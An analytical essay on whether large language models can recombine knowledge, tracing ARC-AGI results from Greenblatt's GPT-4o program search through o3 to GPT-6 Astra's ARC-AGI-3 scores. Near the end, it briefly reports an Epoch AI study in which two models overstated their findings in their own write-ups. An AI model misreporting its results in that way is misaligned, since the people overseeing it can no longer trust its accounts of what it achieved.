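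Pure reversals remained hard. To find a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed people it recalled (an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist) and checked each one's description. This worked much better than answering immediately, but still far less well than having the facts in the prompt. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined training methods that do overcome the reversal curse. They found little evidence that the resulting models store a fact as a single unit. The two directions seem to be stored as separate entries, which fits Chollet's picture of a database fairly well.

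The Gemini result counts against the claim that fixed networks have "zero ability" to recombine, because the model's weights did not change during the test. Chollet could answer that writing out a chain of thought is a form of test-time adaptation, which he accepts. Scale maximalists could say the same, since they had asked for this combination of reinforcement learning and test-time computation.

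### Long multiplication and other compositions

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied three tasks that require chaining many simple operations: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 4, 5, the best choice is 3 and 5. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew.

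After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions produced the same result. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size it had not practised, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. Correct answers were also more common when the training data contained the same partial calculations. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match remembered pieces of calculations instead of following a general method. The evidence is correlational, though the faulty working makes their conclusion more convincing.

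Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors compound. If each step is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and no error is corrected, the chance of n correct steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a model completes 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The same calculation applies to a person who never checks their work. It doesn't apply to a model that finds and corrects its mistakes, and Dziri and colleagues recommend methods that refine an answer repeatedly. Their experiments stop at GPT-4, so the results can't show whether later reasoning models have learned to correct their mistakes.

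### Does composition improve with scale?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested recombination more directly in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They defined each task by adding together a few modules, which are blocks of numbers, to make a function that a network had to imitate. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16. They trained plain networks on some combinations and tested them on others.

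Large enough networks trained on enough tasks succeeded on new combinations. Their predictions scored between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect, across all six ways the researchers specified the task. They scored 0.97 when the task was specified only by examples, much as in an ARC puzzle. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, so it does not have to memorise every combination.

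These networks recombined modules with fixed weights and without reasoning aloud, so "zero ability to recombine" is too strong. But their performance fell if a module was missing or rare in training, or if one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. The rule for combining modules was also always the same, whereas a new ARC puzzle may need its pieces combined in an unfamiliar way. And the tasks were synthetic. Nobody knows the modules of the real world, so it is hard to say whether web text covers them.

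Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that diverse data, "not mere data scale", drives composition in vision models. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no significant gain on new combinations in visual reasoning when its models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. Those models are much smaller than language models, but Redhardt and colleagues also used small networks, so size alone does not explain why the results differ.

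### A 50,000-fold increase for ten points

Chollet's most direct evidence against pretraining scaling is how little it raised scores on the first version of ARC-AGI. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, he writes, base language models grew roughly 50,000-fold, while their scores rose from 0% to around 10%. He thinks his readers would easily exceed 95%. Scores on other benchmarks improved far more over those years, but he regards those benchmarks as memory tests, on which a model with a larger memory naturally does better.

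A 50,000-fold increase is between 15 and 16 doublings, so each doubling added about 0.6 of a percentage point. At that rate, no affordable model would reach 85%. However, scores may not rise in a straight line. Patel pointed out that scores on other benchmarks had risen slowly and then rapidly, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries can improve a lot before its score rises noticeably. The estimated gain per doubling also depends on which score is used as the end point. In August 2024, Chollet gave a score of 21% for Claude 3.5, while most leading models scored between 5% and 9%.

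A much smaller system is better evidence for his point. Jack Cole's model had 240 million parameters and scored about 35%. Cole had trained it on millions of generated puzzles, and it also adjusted its weights to each new puzzle during the test. Chollet told Patel that without this adjustment it would get 1 or 2%. Some of the gain came from other techniques, and training on so many similar puzzles is hardly what Chollet means by intelligence, but the model still outscored far larger ones that did not adapt to each puzzle. By late 2025 he had hardened his conclusion, saying in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

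### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

Greenblatt began his experiment a few days before Patel recorded the podcast. Patel had discussed ARC-AGI with one of Greenblatt's colleagues, who was sure that language models could beat the best score so far. Greenblatt gave GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and as text, including lists of connected shapes and of the cells that changed. The prompt, usually about 30,000 tokens, included worked examples of the reasoning he wanted. GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle, each an attempt at the hidden rule, and ordinary software ran them on the examples. Greenblatt's system showed GPT-4o the output of the 12 most promising programs and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. The system then chose the answer by a vote among the outputs of the programs that reproduced every example.

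The system solved 50% of 100 puzzles drawn at random from the public test set. On easier puzzles from the training set it solved 72%, against 85% for people. The work took six days and about $40,000. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, and better prompts and corrections added more:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
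| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| All prompts, with corrections | about 8,160 | 50% |

ARC Prize gives Greenblatt's score as 43%, with 2,048 programs per puzzle. Differences in method can explain the gap between this and his 50%. He allowed three guesses, and his score falls to 48% with the two that the leaderboard allows. Cutting the number of programs from about 8,160 to 2,048, which is two halvings, lowers it by roughly another six points, to 42%. The puzzles were also different, and with only 100 of them the 50% has a standard error of five points. GPT-4o may have seen the public puzzles in training, but this is less of a concern for the leaderboard score because ARC Prize had not published the puzzles it used. The claim of "SoTA" (state of the art) in Greenblatt's title is less secure. An earlier system had scored 52%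 on the public set, though only 34% on the private one, and he accepted the correction.

Greenblatt concluded that GPT-4o must learn something in context. He argued that picking one program out of several thousand is too weak a procedure to count as learning by itself, and would never work on random Python. Even in a toy language with ten operators, 8,000 random draws would include a particular six-step program less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have used the examples to get close to the right program before the checker ran. This is a good argument against the claim that models learn nothing from a prompt, but it does not show that they learn well. Greenblatt called GPT-4o "very dumb" in the same post.

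Chollet counts a language model joined to a code interpreter as program synthesis, with the network supplying intuition and the search supplying rigour. By that definition, the experiment supports his hybrid approach. Greenblatt objected that if any use of Python qualifies, the claim that AI needs symbolic methods has little content, since human programmers run their code too. Other readers credited Greenblatt, who had designed the strategy. His prompts raised the score considerably, but they contained no solutions to the test puzzles.

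One proposed way to separate the model's contribution from the search's is to put a weaker model into the same system. Greenblatt expected the score to fall almost to zero with GPT-2 or GPT-3, because they can barely program, and to fall less with Llama 3 70B. Such a result would show that the search needs a capable model, but not whether the model contributes reasoning or just competent Python. A fairer test would use several models that program about equally well and run each with and without the search. The entry described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* built on Greenblatt's idea but changed both the model and the search, so its result cannot show how much each contributed.

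## What have test results since late 2024 shown?

In the June 2024 interview, Patel asked Chollet whether LLMs would be on track to general intelligence if the following year's biggest model scored 80% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would do it in a year. If one did, he would want to know how, because a developer could train a model on millions of similar puzzles and count on some overlap with the test. He said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new to it. Patel suggested that models were already within the human range and might saturate the test "pretty soon".

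### o3 and its price

On 20 December 2024, six months after the interview, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to Chollet's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs. ARC Prize does not publish these puzzles but does send them to companies' models for testing. With about 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5%. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The extra computation amounts to roughly seven and a half doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average, and the number of failures fell by about half.

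The cost is less certain than the score. Willison reports that ARC Prize paid $6,677 to run the cheaper setting on the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, which would put the expensive setting near $2,900 a puzzle. *Deep Learning with Python* rounds the scores to 76% and 88% but puts the costs several times higher, at about $200 and over $20,000 a puzzle. OpenAI had not settled o3's price when ARC Prize published the results, so any dollar figure depends on an assumed price, though the ratio of 172 between the two settings does not.

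Chollet's forecast failed if o3 is an LLM and the expensive setting counts. Willison doubted that o3 "even qualifies as an LLM any more". Excusing the forecast on that ground doesn't look like changing the criteria after the fact, because Chollet had already told Patel in June that LLMs lacked active adaptation during the test. Chollet called the result surprising and said all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

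### Search, or a better-trained model?

Chollet thinks o3 works by program search, with plain English as the programming language. In the puzzle where a red shape slides until it touches a blue one, one chain of thought might start with the idea that shapes change colour and end when that fails on the second example. Another might start with the idea that red moves until it touches blue, which fits every example and so becomes the instructions for drawing the answer. Chollet supposed that a second network scores the chains as they develop and directs the search towards the promising ones, somewhat as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches a tree of moves. He said this was speculation. If he is right, o3 is a form of the hybrid he had been recommending, and each chain of thought is a new recombination of things the model had already learned.

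On the rival reading, reinforcement learning rewards chains of thought that end in correct answers, so the model learns to write one long chain in which it tries an idea, detects the failure and tries another. This requires no separate search. More computation then allows longer chains, or more chains to choose from. This is close to the easy addition that Patel's scale maximalists had expected.

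One could test the two readings by limiting o3 to a single chain of thought and seeing how far its score falls. Without that test, the prices of later models are some indirect evidence. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 a puzzle, about a four-hundredth of the $200 it gives for o3. That is too little money to explore an enormous number of paths. If o3 relied on a vast search, later models seem to have learned to find the right path sooner, which favours the scaling side's emphasis on training. However, cheaper computation must explain part of the price drop, and training on ARC-like puzzles may explain more.

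Both sides had said beforehand that test-time computation was necessary, so o3 confirms what they agreed on. They disagreed about how hard it would be to add. The work took longer than the six months between the interview and o3, since it had begun well before the interview. Chollet recalls that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis hinted at similar research in June 2023. Pretraining alone did worst. All the top entries in the 2024 ARC Prize competition searched or trained during the test, according to the book.

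In January 2025 Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how much. He had already predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation, while a smart person with no training would still score over 95%.

### ARC-AGI-2 lasts a little over a year

The forecast held up in ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison, where the released o3 scored 6.5% on its high setting and Claude Opus 4 led with 8.6%. Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which answered without extended reasoning, scored 0.0%. The released o3 cost only $0.83 a task, so this was an easier forecast to get right than Chollet's forecast about high computation.

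According to ARC Prize, by December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and a system that the start-up Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% at $30 a task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that later that month Poetiq scored 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, for under $8 a task.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the method behind many of these gains a refinement loop. The system proposes a solution to one puzzle, gets feedback, revises the solution and repeats. Greenblatt's 3,000 corrected programs came from an early version of this loop. The loop is the kind of test-time adaptation Chollet wanted, but Poetiq's gain also came with a newer model in the loop. We can't tell from Poetiq's 54% and 75% scores how much the new model contributed, because they come from different sets of puzzles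 and Poetiq had also changed its prompts and code.

Competition entries, which have to run offline, caught up a year later. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams, including Chen's, scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the forgetful player

The third version puts the player in a game without stating the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better in the 160 runs covered by The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for being both so high and so low.

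OpenAI was puzzled too, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in graph theory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the official harness. The score tripled when OpenAI used its own harness, which preserved the model's reasoning between moves and used compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

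In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a larger increase, from 30% to 100%, when it put Claude Opus 5 inside an agent system called AVO. NVIDIA used the public games, which developers can study beforehand, so the score is weaker evidence of how the system handles new situations than a score on unpublished games would be.

That result came on 3 September, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep during a game. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize tried several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

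| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra cost less to run when it did more thinking, because it took fewer actions and so made fewer calls to the model. It used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

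A high score requires both a good model and a working memory, much as a strong chess player would do badly after forgetting everything between moves except a few notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in its title. The adapter supplies memory, but nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies any knowledge of the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had very similar help in July and its score tripled, which from a base of 7.8% would mean about 23%, while Astra scored 99.9%. Constantin adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, but the article gives the same two headline scores.

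The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and the models rank differently on it. Faisal reports that by December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, although Astra scored 100% with an adapter. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. The competition's best offline entry reached 72.56%, and its $700,000 Grand Prize is unclaimed. First place in the paper track went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who give a model the complete record of its observations and actions and let it search that record with code.

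### Is this the missing recombination?

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game state and planning moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces ARC Prize's example from a game with a hub and adjustable mechanisms. Part of Astra's note reads "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which records the level, the hub's direction and the length of a mechanism. Astra also worked out which control performed which operation.

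This closely fits Chollet's description of on-the-fly recombination. Astra combined the old ideas of direction, length and rotation into a model of a new game, then acted on that model. The book's claim that deep learning models have "zero ability" to recombine at test time does not hold for a system like this one. Chollet can again reply that the model adapts during the test. That is consistent with what he said in 2024, but his criticism then applies to few of the systems that people now use for hard problems.

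Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls the result "extraordinarily vindicating". A scaling proponent could be just as pleased, because the symbols appear in the output of a product from OpenAI, the company most associated with scaling. Who is right depends on how Astra works internally, and Marcus complains that outsiders know little about that. He also says nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks where a computer can't check the answer.

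It is also unclear how much Astra relies on the shorthand, since a model can write tidy notes and choose its moves some other way. Someone could test this by changing a length in the notes from 1 to 2 and seeing whether Astra plans for the longer mechanism. Training also makes the results harder to interpret. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, and a company could produce many more like them to train on. Chollet warned about this kind of preparation in 2024. Testing on the semi-private games rules out stored solutions, but a model could still have practiced on similar games.

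ARC Prize describes the standard harness as carrying notes through one environment. Chollet's ideal system would keep a good abstraction and reuse it in later games. Astra's results show that it quickly builds a model of each game, but not that it builds up a library of abstractions from one game to the next.

### Three ways of counting efficiency

Chollet objected in the book that o3's performance resembled "cracking a code with a supercomputer", since intelligence means getting results with few resources. The objection is now much weaker if resources are measured in money. The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 to the same standard fell by a factor of about 400 within a year, and the highest ARC-AGI-2 score of 2025 cost a fraction of what o3 had cost on easier puzzles.

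On actions, which show how much experience of a new game a player needs, Astra does better than most people.

Large models still seem to use training data inefficiently compared with small ones. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, that started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It trained on no text, only about a thousand puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not their answers. The network reads each input grid and output grid as one sequence and learns to continue it, while a learned set of numbers for each puzzle represents its rule. It scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles. On its cheaper setting, o3 scored 82.8% on the same 400 puzzles but cost about 10,000 times as much.

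Vakde's network is a transformer trained by gradient descent, a combination Chollet criticises for needing so much data. The result therefore shows that some of that need comes from how people train networks. It also depends on learning during the test, as Chollet would expect. But the same approach scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde points out that the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles, so the network had already been trained on puzzles that use each one.

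Other tiny systems also scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize reports that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and improves its answer in repeated passes, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains on a single puzzle with no other data and scores between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which has no network to train, scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The gap has since narrowed. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026.

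All of these small systems have a far narrower range than Astra, which can write software as well as play ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's conversion ratio is supposed to allow for these differences, but the result depends on what counts as experience. Astra's ratio may be very poor despite its range if all of its training counts, but it beats the median person if only the moves inside the game count.

Patel raised a related difficulty in 2024, when he said that people's grasp of space and objects took billions of years to evolve. Chollet treats this knowledge as a prior and assumes that everyone who takes the test has it. A model has to learn it from data, and no one has worked out how much of its training should count as acquiring that prior.

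### Two results from outside the puzzles

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. More exactly, for any fixed ε above zero, it should stay below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

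The model may well have memorised every technique in the disproof, but it could not have memorised the disproof itself, because none existed. Combining known techniques to reach an unknown result is recombination in the ordinary sense, so the disproof is hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve what they have stored. It is weak evidence about efficiency, because a single proof can be worth a great deal of computation.

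Epoch AI, a research group, found a clearer limit in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results can't show whether models had become better at inventing.

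ARC Prize now aims to test the same ability. According to Faisal, its team thinks frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.
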